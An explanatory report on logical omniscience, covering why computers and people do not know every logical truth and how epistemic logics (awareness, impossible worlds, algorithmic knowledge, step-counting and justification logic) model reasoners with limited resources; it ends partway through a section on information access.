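# Logical omniscience, and whether computers that learn logical truths can reliably act on them

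## Why does a computer that runs on logic not know every logical truth?

Logical omniscience means knowing every logical truth and everything that follows from whatever else one knows. In this report, a logical truth is a statement that reasoning alone can show to be true. It may be a law of logic ("either it is raining or it is not"), a theorem that follows from stated axioms, or the result of a fully specified computation ("the last digit of 7 raised to the power 1,000 is 1").

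Philosophers came across logical omniscience as an unwanted by-product of formal rules for knowledge. The Finnish logician Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) gave logicians their standard way of writing such rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019), Hintikka noted early in the book that we can't infer "he knows that q" from "he knows that p" just because q follows from p. The person may not have seen the connection, especially when p and q are complicated. The formal rules, however, always allow the inference. Philosophers now call this mismatch the problem of logical omniscience, and computer scientists and economists have since studied it too.

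Artemov and Kuznets (2014), in *Logical omniscience as infeasibility*, give two stock examples. The rules of chess determine whether a player has a strategy that never loses, and a large number determines its own prime factors. A logically omniscient reasoner would know any such strategy as soon as it knew the rules, and the factors as soon as it knew the number. Neither people nor computers can do this. This may seem odd for computers, which make few careless mistakes and are built from logic circuits.

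### Obeying logic and holding logical truths

A processor consists of logic gates, tiny circuits that turn input voltages into an output voltage by a fixed rule. An AND gate outputs 1 when both its inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. A NOT gate turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1. Enough gates connected together can add numbers, compare words and run programs. Barring a hardware fault, each state of the machine follows from the state before it by exact rules.

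This describes how the machine gets from one state to the next. Whether it holds a particular truth depends on what its program can report when asked or use in a later step. A pocket calculator follows the laws of arithmetic but contains no information about whether there are infinitely many primes. A one-line program that prints "2 + 2 = 5" can run on gates that work perfectly. Working gates guarantee only that the machine carries out its program, and the program may leave out nearly everything worth knowing or get it wrong.

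*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) opens with a remark by Alan Turing, a founder of computer science. Turing thought philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone to assume that when a mind meets a fact, "all consequences of that fact spring into the mind simultaneously with it". He granted that this assumption is often useful, but it is false for both minds and machines.

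The assumption comes in several strengths. Artemov and Kuznets list six, of which three carry most of the weight. (An agent here is whatever does the knowing, a person or a program.)

1. Knowledge of all logical truths: if A is a logical truth, the agent knows A.
2. Closure under consequence: if A follows from things the agent knows, the agent knows A. Logicians call a set of beliefs with this property deductively closed.
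3. Closure under equivalence: if logic guarantees that A and B are true in exactly the same circumstances, an agent who knows A also knows B.

Closure under consequence is the strongest condition and implies the others. A law of logic follows without any premises, so a set of beliefs closed under consequence contains every such law. The set is also closed under equivalence, because equivalent statements follow from each other. Closure under equivalence is weaker, but it still has a strong implication. All laws of logic are equivalent because each holds in every circumstance, so an agent whose knowledge is closed under equivalence and who knows one trivial law, such as "if p then p", knows them all.

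Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2026), in *Ignorance with(out) Grasping*, adapt an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker to show how a real person can know one statement without knowing a logically equivalent one. William III of England, who died in 1702, was in a position to know that England could avoid a war with France. A longer statement adds that England either can or cannot avoid a nuclear war with France. The addition is trivially true, so the two statements are equivalent. But William had no concept of nuclear war, so he could not have considered the longer statement however much time he had to think. A program can also lack a way to represent a question, and then no amount of processing will let it know the answer.

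Most failures of omniscience are plainer, and they raise a puzzle central to Artemov and Kuznets's paper. Any rational agent should be able to infer B from A and "if A then B". But a long proof consists only of simple inferences like this one. If each step preserves knowledge, so does the whole chain, and an agent who knows the axioms also knows the theorem. Avoiding this conclusion seems to require declaring some step too hard for the agent, even though every step is easy.

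Their answer is that the trouble lies in the number of steps, which no list of permitted inferences mentions. Compare chess with tic-tac-toe. As problems in game theory the two hardly differ, and in each the rules fix the best play. But tic-tac-toe has few enough positions for an adult to learn a strategy that never loses, and chess has far too many for anyone to have worked one out. (The formal models of knowers who stop short, which try to build this into the rules themselves, are a subject of their own.)

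### Proofs, and doubts that thinking can remove

An axiom is a statement accepted as a starting point. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which either is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by one of a few fixed rules. A theorem is the last statement of a proof.

The usual axioms for the whole numbers are called Peano arithmetic, or PA. Some define how "the next number after" behaves, and others define addition and multiplication. The rest express induction, the principle that if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. Some proofs in PA are routine, such as the proof that 1 + 1 = 2. If S stands for "the next number after", then 1 is S0 and 2 is SS0. One axiom gives x + 0 = x, and another gives x + Sy = S(x + y). By the second, S0 + S0 = S(S0 + 0), which equals SS0 by the first.

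PA can express statements about programs and proofs as well as about sums. Once every string of symbols has a code number, "this list of lines is a proof of that sentence" becomes a relation between two numbers. A program can compute whether the relation holds, as the course chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency* sets out, by checking that each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. Finding a proof is not routine in this way because, as Church and Turing found, no program can tell for every statement whether it is a theorem of PA. Suber, in *Gödel's Proof*, warns readers not to confuse a test for proofs with a test for theorems.

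An agent who has not found a proof is uncertain, but this differs from ordinary uncertainty about the world. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference with a computer that has one input wire and one output wire. Someone who knows exactly what program it runs may still be unsure of its output because the input depends on a coin tossed out of sight. This uncertainty is empirical, and they can remove it only by looking at the coin. The program might instead ignore its input and compute whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is odd or even. Few people know the answer, but their uncertainty is logical because the definition of π already determines the answer, and they could find it by thinking more, without looking at the world.

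An ordinary laptop can resolve this doubt in well under a second. No known method could compute digit number 10^100, even with all the machines on Earth, though the definition determines that digit just as completely. A logically omniscient agent could be uncertain about the coin but not about either digit.

### Questions that no program can settle in general

In the 1920s the mathematician David Hilbert hoped for a mechanical procedure that would determine whether any given well-formed mathematical statement is true. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Turing independently proved that no such procedure exists, even for deciding only whether a statement is a law of logic.

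Turing's line of argument shows that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program eventually halts on that input or runs for ever. Suppose such a program, H, existed. Then one could write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program would halt if given its own text as input. If H outputs "halts", D goes into an endless loop, and if H outputs "runs for ever", D halts. When D is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H outputs, which contradicts the assumption that H is always correct.

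The result carries over to proofs. If a program halts, PA can prove that it does, because the step-by-step record of the run can be written out as a proof. PA also never proves that a program halts when it doesn't, assuming, as nearly everyone does, that PA is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true. So a program that could tell whether PA proves any given statement could also tell whether any given program halts. No program can do that, so provability in PA is undecidable, meaning that no program answers every case correctly.

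A program can still list every theorem of PA if it runs forever. It goes through all strings of symbols, shortest first, checks whether each is a correct proof, and prints the last line of each one that is. Every theorem of PA has a proof, and every proof is a finite string, so the program eventually reaches a proof of each theorem.

If a statement has not appeared after a year, its proof may be the next string in line or may not exist, and the list gives no way to tell which. No computable rule can set a deadline for the search either. If a rule could take the length of a statement and return a proof length beyond which there was no point in looking, the machine could search up to that length and, finding no proof, answer "not a theorem". That would be a decision procedure for provability, and Church and Turing showed that none exists. As statements get longer, the longest waits therefore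 outgrow every formula that a computer could evaluate.

Kurt Gödel had already found a different limit in 1931. According to his first incompleteness theorem, as stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, any consistent formal system that can carry out a certain amount of arithmetic has statements in its language that it can neither prove nor disprove. (A system is consistent if it never proves a contradiction.) Turing's later result shows roughly why. If PA proved or refuted every statement, a machine that lists proofs could decide any statement by running until it reached a proof of the statement or of its denial, but Turing's result rules out such a decision procedure.

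Gödel's argument produces an example. Write □φ for the arithmetical sentence that is true exactly when PA contains a proof of φ. Using code numbers, Gödel built a sentence G for which PA proves that G holds if and only if □G does not. Suppose PA proved G. That proof would be a finite object that PA can check, so PA would also prove □G. But PA would also derive the denial of □G from G, so PA would be inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, it has no proof of G. G is true exactly when PA has no proof of it, so G is true. A sound system does not disprove a truth, so PA has no disproof of G either.

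Adding G to the axioms helps only a little, because the enlarged system has a Gödel sentence of its own. By Gödel's second theorem, PA also cannot prove the truth that PA is consistent. Because G is not a theorem of PA, an agent could know every consequence of PA without knowing G. Stronger systems can prove G but leave other sentences open, so no single list of axioms that a program could work from proves every truth about the whole numbers and no falsehoods.

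The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued from this theorem that no machine could do what human mathematicians do, because mathematicians can see that some systems are consistent even though those systems cannot prove it. Aaronson sides with their critics. The theorem applies to a computer that only ever asserts the theorems of one consistent system. Mathematicians, including Gottlob Frege, have been wrong about the consistency of their own systems. The theorem does not apply to them, or to a computer that may make the same sort of mistake.

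### Questions that a program could settle, at a price

Nearly all the problems that people want solved are computable, as Aaronson points out, but solving them can take more time or memory than is available. These limits stop computers more often than undecidability does, though undecidability gets most of the attention.

The simplest part of logic deals with statements built with "and", "or", "not" and "if" from basic sentences that may each be true or false. It is decidable, meaning that a computer can always determine whether a formula is a law of logic, by checking whether it comes out true under every combination of true and false for its variables. A formula with n variables has 2^n combinations, so each added variable doubles the work, and a machine twice as fast can handle only one more variable in the same time. A machine that checks a billion combinations a second needs about a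 second for 30 variables, about 36 and a half years for 60, and some 4 × 10^13 years for 100, which is nearly three thousand times the present age of the universe.

In practice, programs called SAT solvers look for an assignment that makes a formula true without writing out the full table. They drop blocks of rows as soon as a partial assignment fails, and use each failure to narrow the search. They can often handle formulas with many thousands of variables that come from checking computer chips, but they do very badly on others, including some that look easy. One of Aaronson's examples is the pigeonhole principle, the fact, obvious even to a child, that n + 1 pigeons cannot occupy n holes with at most one to a hole. For 1,000 holes, the formula has about a million variables, one for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole. The standard solvers of the time would have tried different arrangements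 of pigeons for an exponential number of steps. Researchers in proof complexity have shown that large classes of algorithms must take exponential time on this formula and others like it.

An algorithm outside those classes might do better. Whether some algorithm does well on every formula is a form of the most famous open problem in computer science, which Gödel came close to stating in a letter to John von Neumann in 1956. Gödel suggested asking whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols, rather than whether it has any proof at all. This question is decidable, since one can try every string of up to n symbols. But for n = 1,000, even with only two symbols to choose from, there are 2^1000 strings of exactly that length, far too many for a computer to try. Gödel wrote that a method of finding the proof in a number of steps that grows only like n, or n², would have "consequences of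 the greatest magnitude", because a machine could take over the mathematician's work on yes-or-no questions. The mathematician would pick an n so large that, if the machine found no proof, there would be no point in thinking further about the problem.

Computer scientists call a method efficient if its running time stays below some fixed power of the size of the problem, such as n² or n³. They write P for the class of problems that an efficient method can solve, and NP for the class whose proposed solutions an efficient method can check. Finding a proof of at most n symbols is in NP because proofs are easy to check. It is also among the hardest problems in NP, since an efficient method for it would give an efficient method for every problem in the class. Whether P and NP are the same was still open when Aaronson wrote, with a million-dollar prize for the answer, though he reported that essentially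 all specialists assume they differ. A single row of a truth table is enough to show that a formula is not a law of propositional logic, but nobody knows a kind of proof that is short for every formula that is a law. Halpern and Pucella's *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* (2011) classifies the problem of recognising these laws as co-NP-complete, and no known method is guaranteed to solve it quickly in every case.

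All of that rests on a conjecture, but in other parts of logic mathematicians have proved that long running times are unavoidable. Presburger arithmetic is PA with addition but without multiplication. Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929 that a mechanical procedure decides every statement in it, so Gödel's theorem does not apply. In 1974 Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved that any such procedure must, for some statements of length n, take at least 2^(2^(cn)) steps, where c is a fixed positive constant. Once cn reaches 10, this number has more than 300 digits. So although the theory is decidable, it contains questions that no physical computer will answer, whatever algorithms anyone discovers.

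Even a reasoner who always went straight to the shortest proof could run out of room to write it down. Using Gödel's method, one can build a fairly short sentence that is true exactly when it has no proof in PA with fewer than 10^100 symbols. If it had such a proof, PA would also prove that the proof exists, and so refute the sentence. So, provided PA is consistent, there is no such proof, and the sentence is true. It is also a theorem of PA, because a longer proof can in principle go through every string below the limit and show that none of them proves the sentence. But any proof in PA needs at least 10^100 symbols, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms.

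The argument in the last paragraph took a few lines because it assumed that PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove. A stronger axiom can thus turn an impossible proof into a trivial one. The truths a reasoner can prove depend on its starting axioms as well as its speed.

### Aaronson's prime

Aaronson argues that the ordinary notion of knowing a mathematical fact already involves computing time. He therefore rejects the view that philosophers can treat knowledge separately and leave computing time to engineers. His best example is a prime number.

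When he wrote, the largest known prime was p = 2^43112609 − 1, a number of about 13 million digits. Given a proof that 2^k − 1 is prime, most mathematicians would call that number a known prime even if k were so large that no memory on Earth could hold its digits. A natural suggestion is that a prime is known if an expression picks out exactly one number and someone has proved that this number is prime.

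But then anyone can beat the record at once. Let p′ be the first prime larger than p. Exactly one such number exists, because there are infinitely many primes, and it is prime by definition. One can also write a program that is sure to find it within a time limit fixed in advance, because there is always a prime between p and 2p. So p′ passes both tests, yet nobody would accept it as a new record.

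Aaronson proposes that p and p′ differ in the algorithm that comes with the description. Given k, one can compute the decimal digits of p = 2^k − 1 in a number of steps that grows modestly with the number of digits. The obvious way to find p′, the first prime above p, is to test the numbers after p one at a time. Each test is efficient, but nobody can prove that the search will be short. Number theorists believe that the gaps between primes are small, and a conjecture by Harald Cramér puts them at no more than roughly n² for primes of n digits. But even the Riemann hypothesis, if true, is known to give only a bound that grows exponentially with n.

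Aaronson accepts that, under this criterion, a proof of Cramér's conjecture would make "the first prime larger than p" describe a known prime, even if nobody had calculated a new digit. That may seem odd, but the criterion fits the way mathematicians talk better than the alternatives, which either require a printout of the digits or count p′ as known already.

Aaronson also discusses an example from Stalnaker. Someone asked whether 43 × 37 = 1591 can work it out quickly, for instance as 40² − 3², but most people asked for the prime factors of 1591 are stuck, even though the two answers have the same content. If knowledge is a relation between a person and a fact, it is hard to say whether this person knows the fact. Aaronson suggests that much of what people call knowledge is having a method, as in knowing Spanish or the rules of bridge. The person in the example has a fast method for multiplying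 but not for factoring. The difference is slight for numbers of this size, but it grows with the number of digits, n. Multiplication by the school method takes about n² steps, while the best known factoring method for ordinary computers takes a number of steps that grows roughly like 2 raised to the cube root of n, a gap on which much of the encryption on the internet depends.

This also gives Aaronson a reply to the puzzle about small steps. An agent that knows how to do A and how to do B can always know how to do both in sequence without becoming logically omniscient. In 1965 Alan Cobham listed a few basic functions and ways to combine them, which together produce exactly the functions that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time. Combining them any number of times never produces a function outside that class. An agent whose know-how is closed under Cobham's rules is in that respect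 perfectly consistent and rational, but it still has no general method for perfect play at chess on an n × n board, which provably has no polynomial-time solution.

Aaronson does not think this solves the problem of logical omniscience, and says that complexity theory has not yet come close to doing so. One of the three objections he raises is that an agent who "knows how" to compute every efficient function seems to have no algorithms left to learn, so this may only move the difficulty elsewhere. He replies that someone may be able to carry out a method without knowing that it is the right one for the task, but this reply needs an account of how people know about algorithms, which he does not have.

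The second objection is that all these results concern problems that grow without limit, while an actual chessboard has 64 squares. Perfect play on it takes perhaps 10^60 steps, which counts as efficient under the official definition because the number is fixed. Aaronson can only answer that the growth rate has usually been a good guide to real difficulty, and that one should trust it until it fails in a particular case. This seems fair as a rule of thumb, but it is a poor definition of what somebody knows about one particular position.

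His remaining objection concerns how to match a single question to a method. The question of whether 432,150 is composite (divisible by a whole number other than 1 and itself) is a case of "is this large number composite?", which people find very hard to answer. It is also a case of "is this large number, which ends in 0, composite?", which they can answer at a glance. A person who doesn't notice the final zero may start trying divisors such as 7. So on Aaronson's own account, having a fast method is only part of knowing, since the agent must also recognise that the method fits the question.

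## How can a reasoner that has not drawn every conclusion be described?

Complexity theory helps explain why an agent has not worked out some truth, but it does not provide a way to write down what the agent does know so that someone else can reason about it. Hintikka's 1962 model provides one, and nearly all the alternatives modify it. However, the model also makes every agent logically omniscient.

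### Why Hintikka's model makes everyone omniscient

The model begins with a set of scenarios, which philosophers usually call possible worlds. In each world, every basic sentence is either true or false, and the ordinary meanings of "and", "not" and "if" determine whether longer sentences are true. The agent's information rules out some of the worlds. Logicians write KA for "the agent knows A", which is true exactly when A is true in every remaining world.

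Two basic sentences, "the train is late" and "the platform is crowded", give four possible worlds. A commuter knows that if the train is late then the platform is crowded, which rules out the world with a late train and an uncrowded platform. An announcement that the train is late rules out the two worlds in which it is on time. The platform is crowded in the one remaining world, so in the model the commuter knows that it is crowded without having inferred it.

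The general argument has the same shape. Suppose an agent knows A and also knows "if A then B".

1. By the definition of knowledge, both statements are true in every world that the agent has not ruled out.
2. In any world where both are true, B is true as well, since otherwise "if A then B" would be false there.
3. So B is true in every world that the agent has not ruled out, and by the definition the agent knows B.

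The same reasoning applies to conclusions that need long proofs. B follows from some premises if no world makes the premises true and B false, so an agent that knows the premises also knows B, however long the proof is. Logical truths are true in every world, so even an agent that has ruled out no worlds knows them all. If the worlds obey the laws of arithmetic, the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is the same in each of them, and every agent knows it.

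Versions of the model differ on whether an agent can "know" something false and whether it always knows what it knows and what it doesn't. The argument for logical omniscience doesn't depend on any of these features, so dropping them doesn't avoid the problem. Duc points out in *Reasoning about Rational, but not Logically Omniscient Agents* that omniscience already appears in the weakest standard system of this kind.

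### Stalnaker's question

Stalnaker pointed out in 1991 that an agent that already has every consequence of its information has no reason to compute anything, so a model that assumes such agents leaves out most of what reasoners do. A defender might compare the model to a physicist's frictionless plane, which is informative because real planes behave more and more like it as friction decreases. Stalnaker questioned this kind of defence by asking what the model is an idealisation of.

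Some defenders reply that the model is a standard for how agents ought to think. Yap, in *Idealization, epistemic logic, and epistemology*, sets this reply aside and treats epistemic logic as descriptive, by analogy with the idealised models scientists use. The reply seems weak for agents with limited time. Nobody is at fault for not knowing the factors of a thousand-digit number, and an agent with an hour to make a decision should not spend it deriving irrelevant theorems.

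Duc gives a better answer, that the model correctly describes what logicians call implicit knowledge. On this reading, KA means "A follows from what the agent knows", so the consequences of A follow too. But explaining or predicting what an agent does requires its explicit knowledge, which is what it actually has. An eavesdropper implicitly knows the factors of a large public number as soon as they see it, and the encryption is safe only because they don't know them explicitly. Solaki (2017) similarly points out in *Steps out of Logical Omniscience* that many games would be pointless if players always followed the winning strategy that the position implies.

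The repairs are therefore attempts to describe explicit knowledge. The most direct one attaches a list of sentences to each world and counts the agent as knowing whatever is on the list. This avoids omniscience, but Halpern and Pucella remark in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* that one must find out everything the agent knows before building the model, so the model does not help anyone discover it. Artemov and Kuznets ask how each repair would explain an adult's defeat at tic-tac-toe, a game that an omniscient player never loses. Under this repair, the adult lost because the list did not include the instructions for not losing.

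### Awareness

Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern repair Hintikka's account by adding to each world a set of sentences of which the agent is aware. The agent implicitly knows A when A is true in every world it has not ruled out. It explicitly knows A if A is also in this awareness set.

William III, who had no concept of nuclear war, fits this well. Suppose an agent is unaware of a sentence exactly when that sentence contains a basic sentence the agent does not grasp. William is then aware of "England can avoid a war with France" and may know it, but he is unaware of the longer, logically equivalent statement that mentions nuclear war, so he does not know it. Halpern and Pucella report that economists who model people with incomplete awareness nearly always use a version of this rule. Building such a model takes no more work than building Hintikka's.

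However, the rule only explains ignorance that comes from missing concepts. Anyone who grasps all the basic sentences is aware of every sentence built from them, and so is logically omniscient again. An agent that understands "zero", "next number", "plus" and "times" would know every theorem of PA. So the rule accounts for William's ignorance in Kubyshkina and Petrolo's example, but not for the ignorance of someone who has yet to calculate a distant digit of π.

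The awareness set can instead be any set of sentences. A chess player who overlooks a checkmate was then not aware of it, and the adult who loses at tic-tac-toe was too lazy to consider the reply. But whoever uses the model must explain separately why the set contains some sentences and not others. The model can also misdescribe the agent. If n is prime, it is prime in every possible world, so the model must describe a person who hasn't worked this out as unaware that n is prime. The person would more naturally say that n might be composite.

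### Impossible worlds

According to Bjerring, a model can describe only omniscient agents if every world in it makes all logical truths true. The familiar remedy is to add impossible worlds, where a logical truth may be false. In Veikko Rantala's version, a list determines which sentences are true at each impossible world. The list need not obey any logical law, so it may contain both p and "not p", or neither. The definition of knowledge stays the same, but the worlds an agent has not ruled out may now include impossible ones.

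This gives a natural account of a reasoner, Alice, who doesn't know whether n is prime. She considers two worlds, one where n is prime and one where it is composite. One of them is impossible, but she can't tell which. If she is unsure about k different numbers, she considers 2^k worlds, all but one of them impossible. Each time she tests one of the numbers, she rules out half of the remaining worlds.

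It is hard to decide which impossible worlds to include. A composite number n is the product of two smaller numbers, so it is unclear how Alice, who understands multiplication, could picture a world where those numbers exist and n is still prime. Halpern and Pucella answer that people describe the situations they consider by a short recipe, such as "any combination of these numbers may be prime", without picturing them in that detail. Some of the worlds that fit the recipe turn out to be impossible. A quick test removes the obviously impossible worlds. It might establish that 3 is prime but not that 2^24036583 − 1 is. With more resources, the test removes more worlds.

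They also apply this to databases of rules. Suppose one rule permits women students to play sports, and another forbids women on the faculty to do so. Someone can easily list all combinations of the conditions and add what the rules imply, without checking for contradictions. The list will then include a woman who is both a student and on the faculty, and who is therefore both permitted and not permitted to play.

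This is a convincing picture of how people come to entertain impossibilities, but it shifts the original question to what the quick test should detect. The model does not specify which impossibilities the agent should be able to spot, just as the awareness model does not specify what the agent is aware of. In tic-tac-toe, the adult might lose by guarding against a position that can never arise.

### Knowledge as the output of an algorithm

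Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi give the agent an algorithm. For any sentence, it returns "yes", "no" or "?", and the agent knows the sentence if the algorithm returns "yes". They call the algorithm sound if a "yes" guarantees that the sentence is true in every world the agent has not ruled out, and a "no" guarantees that it is false in at least one of them. A "?" guarantees nothing. (Whether an agent runs its algorithm at the moment when a decision needs the result is another matter.)

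Researchers in computer security have an algorithm of this kind. To check a protocol, they often assume an adversary that can take messages apart, put them together, and decrypt anything for which it holds the key, but cannot break the encryption. Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao gave the standard description of this adversary. Suppose it intercepts a message encrypted with key 1, and a copy of key 1 encrypted with key 2. If it holds key 2, it can decrypt key 1 and then the message, so it knows the message. Otherwise it can read neither. The knowledge algorithm searches for a series of such steps that yields the message, and returns "yes" if it finds one.

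The definition suits adversaries, theorem provers and other programs whose workings are known. It suits Alice less well, because she isn't running any particular test on n, and "she knows that n is prime" would mean that a certain algorithm has classified n as prime. The definition also places hardly any limits on the algorithm. Even a sound algorithm may return "yes" for A and for "if A then B" but "?" for B. The definition also allows the tic-tac-toe player to lose because the algorithm fails at something as simple as counting to three.

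### How the models compare

In one sense, the plain list, awareness, impossible worlds and algorithms can all describe exactly the same agents, though they look like quite different ideas. Halpern and Pucella review the theorem that, for any finite set of sentences, however odd, each approach has a model of an agent that knows those sentences and no others.

In an awareness model, suppose the agent rules out every world. Every sentence is then true in all the remaining worlds, because there are none, so the awareness set alone determines what the agent knows. In an impossible-worlds model, the same result follows if the only world the agent considers possible is an impossible one whose list contains just the chosen sentences. An agent can therefore know "p and q" without knowing p, or know both p and "not p", so no law about knowledge, however modest, holds in all such models.

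If the agent must leave at least one genuine world open, everything it knows must be true in that world, so it can't know both p and "not p". The awareness and impossible-worlds approaches then start to differ. An agent that knows that it knows p must also know p with impossible worlds, but it might not with awareness, because it may be aware of p in every world it considers possible and unaware of it in the actual one. The approaches differ more when the worlds are given probabilities, because awareness still forces equivalent sentences to have the same probability, while impossible worlds allow different ones.

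In most applications, then, expressive power will not settle which model to use, so Halpern and Pucella recommend starting from why the agent is not logically omniscient. If it lacks a concept, an awareness model is the natural choice. If it lacks computing power and its method is known, the algorithmic model is better. If it lacks computing power but its method is unknown or unimportant, an awareness model can be used instead. For example, Alice may want to estimate how likely it is that an eavesdropper has read her message, without caring how. She can use a model in which the eavesdropper is aware of the contents in some worlds and not in others. If the agent has an inaccurate picture of the situation, as in the prime number example, impossible worlds best describe the situation from the agent's own point of view.

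This advice is sensible, but the theorem's awkward consequence remains. Because the framework fits every possible pattern of knowledge, including absurd ones, we cannot use it to predict anything about an agent without adding further constraints.

### Knowledge that grows by steps

Duc describes this as a dilemma between logical omniscience and "logical ignorance". Giving agents a weaker logic does not resolve it, because an agent whose knowledge is closed under a weaker logic still knows all the theorems of that logic, and no real agent does. Duc says one of his own earlier systems failed in this way, since its agents knew every theorem of a three-valued logic. Models that keep only closure under equivalence have a similar defect, as already explained.

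Duc proposes changing what it means for an agent to accept a rule of inference. In Hintikka's model, an agent that accepts the rule already has the conclusion whenever it has the premises, whereas in Duc's it will have the conclusion if it carries out the inference. Suppose an agent knows the single statement "A, and if A then B". Hintikka's model implies that it knows "A and B". Duc's implies only that it will know this after it splits the statement into its two halves, derives B from them, and joins A to B, in that order.

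The last action needs A, so the agent must still know A after deriving B. *Explicit knowledge and reasoning actions*, a section of Duc's thesis, therefore assumes that agents do not forget while they reason. The assumption covers only statements whose truth the agent's thinking can't change. This excludes "I do not know B", because more thought may make it false. For the same reason, Duc gives up the principle that an agent can discover by introspection that it doesn't know something, since it may find the answer while introspecting.

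Since the exact sequence of actions is often unimportant, Duc also introduces an operator, ⟨F⟩, that means "after some course of thought". If an agent knows A and "if A then B", then ⟨F⟩KB is true, though KB may not be. What an agent knows at a given moment need not be closed under any non-trivial rule. Yet for every law of propositional logic A, ⟨F⟩KA is a theorem of the system, so the agent can come to know any such law by thinking. This improves on the earlier models by separating what an agent can work out from what it already knows.

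A drawback of this system is that knowledge only grows, so agents never forget a premise or withdraw a mistake. Solaki (2018), in *A dynamic epistemic logic for resource-bounded agents*, models a somewhat more realistic agent by combining inference steps with impossible worlds. Agents in that system can learn, forget and apply rules of inference, and the model tracks their remaining cognitive capacity. Its design draws on evidence about how well people perform deductions.

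Artemov and Kuznets also object that Duc's operator shows only that some thought is needed, not how much. The same formula describes an adult who will know, after some thought, a strategy that never loses at tic-tac-toe and a chess player who would need longer than the age of the universe to find such a strategy for chess. Duc later proposed operators that count the steps, but according to Artemov and Kuznets this project remained unfinished.

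### The Artemov–Kuznets test

Their own test for systems of epistemic logic compares the size of a claim that somebody knows F with the size of a proof of F. The wording of the claim matters because some claims carry much more information than others. People could state Fermat's Last Theorem for centuries without being any closer to knowing that it was true. For the four-colour theorem, by contrast, the proof assistant Coq, a program that checks formal proofs, produced a long formal term from which another computer can reconstruct and verify the whole proof. The claim "this term proves the theorem" therefore gives a machine enough information to know that the theorem is true.

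The test has a weak and a strong form. A system passes the weak form if there is a fixed polynomial P such that, for every claim "F is known" that is valid in the system, F has a proof of size at most P(s), where s is the size of the claim. So a short proof must exist, though there may be no fast way to find it. A system passes the strong form if an algorithm can construct a proof of F from the claim in polynomial time.

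Hintikka-style logics almost certainly fail both tests. The claim KF is one symbol longer than F, so it contains no information about how hard F is to prove. If such a logic passed the weak test, every law of propositional logic would have a proof of polynomial size that a computer could check efficiently. NP would then equal co-NP, the class of problems where an efficient method can check a proposed refutation. If it passed the strong test, P would equal NP. Most complexity theorists think both equations are false, but nobody has proved this, so the conclusion that these logics fail rests on an unproven assumption.

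Removing the rule that the agent knows every theorem doesn't help. Artemov and Kuznets tried replacing it with "the agent knows every axiom and can apply modus ponens", the rule that takes A and "if A then B" to B. The agent still knows the same theorems, and the proofs get longer. Duc's ⟨F⟩KF has the same problem as KF, because it is also only a few symbols longer than F.

The systems that pass include the reasoning effort in the claim itself. In one such system, K_n A means that the agent can learn A in n steps. An axiom takes one step. If the agent can learn "if A then B" in n steps and A in m steps, it can learn B in n + m + 1 steps, so a conclusion drawn directly from two axioms takes three. The number n adds n to the size of the claim, as if it were written as n strokes. In ordinary digits, a claim about a million steps would be only a few symbols longer than a claim about one step.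 This system passes the weak test if the length of a proof is measured by its number of lines.

Artemov and Kuznets then make the claims more informative. If a claim also records how the steps fit together, as a branching diagram without the formulas, the system passes the weak test even when a proof's size is its total number of symbols. If the claim also records the kind of axiom at the end of each branch, an algorithm can fill in the rest, and the system passes the strong test. This system is essentially part of justification logic, where "the agent knows A" becomes "t is the agent's reason for A" and t encodes a proof. Unlike the failures, these passes do not depend on any unproved assumption about complexity.

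The results explain how chess and tic-tac-toe can differ even though the logic of the two games is the same. Agents are still just as able in principle, since for every theorem A of the step-counting system, K_n A is also a theorem for some n. The results do not determine how many steps a particular agent can take, so anyone describing an actual reasoner still has to choose a limit.

Suppose the limit is 100 units of effort. If A and "if A then B" each take 50 units to derive, the agent knows both. Deriving B from them takes one more easy step, which brings the total to 101, so the agent doesn't know B unless there is an easier route. Raising the limit to 101 lets the agent know B, but the same problem arises for conclusions just beyond the new limit. Requiring the agent to know whatever follows from its knowledge by one easy step removes the problem but makes the agent omniscient again,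 because long proofs consist of such steps.

Models that include impossible worlds, where logical truths can be false, present the same choice. If easy inferences can fail in these worlds, an agent may know A and "if A then B" but not know B, and the model doesn't explain why. If the axioms and every easy inference must hold in every world, then every theorem is true in every world, and the agent knows them all. So any fixed description of what an agent knows either leaves out some easy conclusions, at points that can look arbitrary, or includes every conclusion reachable by easy steps, which makes the agent logically omniscient.

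## When can a reasoner act on a truth it holds?

The models so far specify which sentences an agent knows. But an agent that holds a truth may still be unable to use it when a choice depends on it, because information stored for answering one kind of question can be nearly useless for answering another.

Suppose a program multiplies every pair of the 25 primes below 100, including each prime with itself. It stores the 325 products under their factors, smaller factor first. The program can look up 89 × 97 directly and return 8,633. But to find the prime factors of 8,633, it has to read through the products one at a time. If it starts at 2 × 2 and works upwards in order of the smaller factor, it reaches 8,633 at the 324th entry. With a second table that stored the same 325 equations under their products, it could look up 8,633 directly and return 89 and 97.

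The person in Aaronson's example, who can multiply quickly but not factor, has no fast way to get the answer, whereas the program has already worked it out and saved it. If a decision leaves time for only a hundred look-ups, the first table still doesn't help. The gap grows with the table, and for all primes below a million, the search would cover about three billion entries.

### Information for a task

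Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, make the same point with telephone directories. In the early 1980s, hackers prized "reverse phone books", which contained the same listings as ordinary ones but sorted by number. A hacker who had somebody's number could look up the name, then call and use it to gain the person's trust. The ordinary book also contained the name, but finding it meant reading hundreds of pages.

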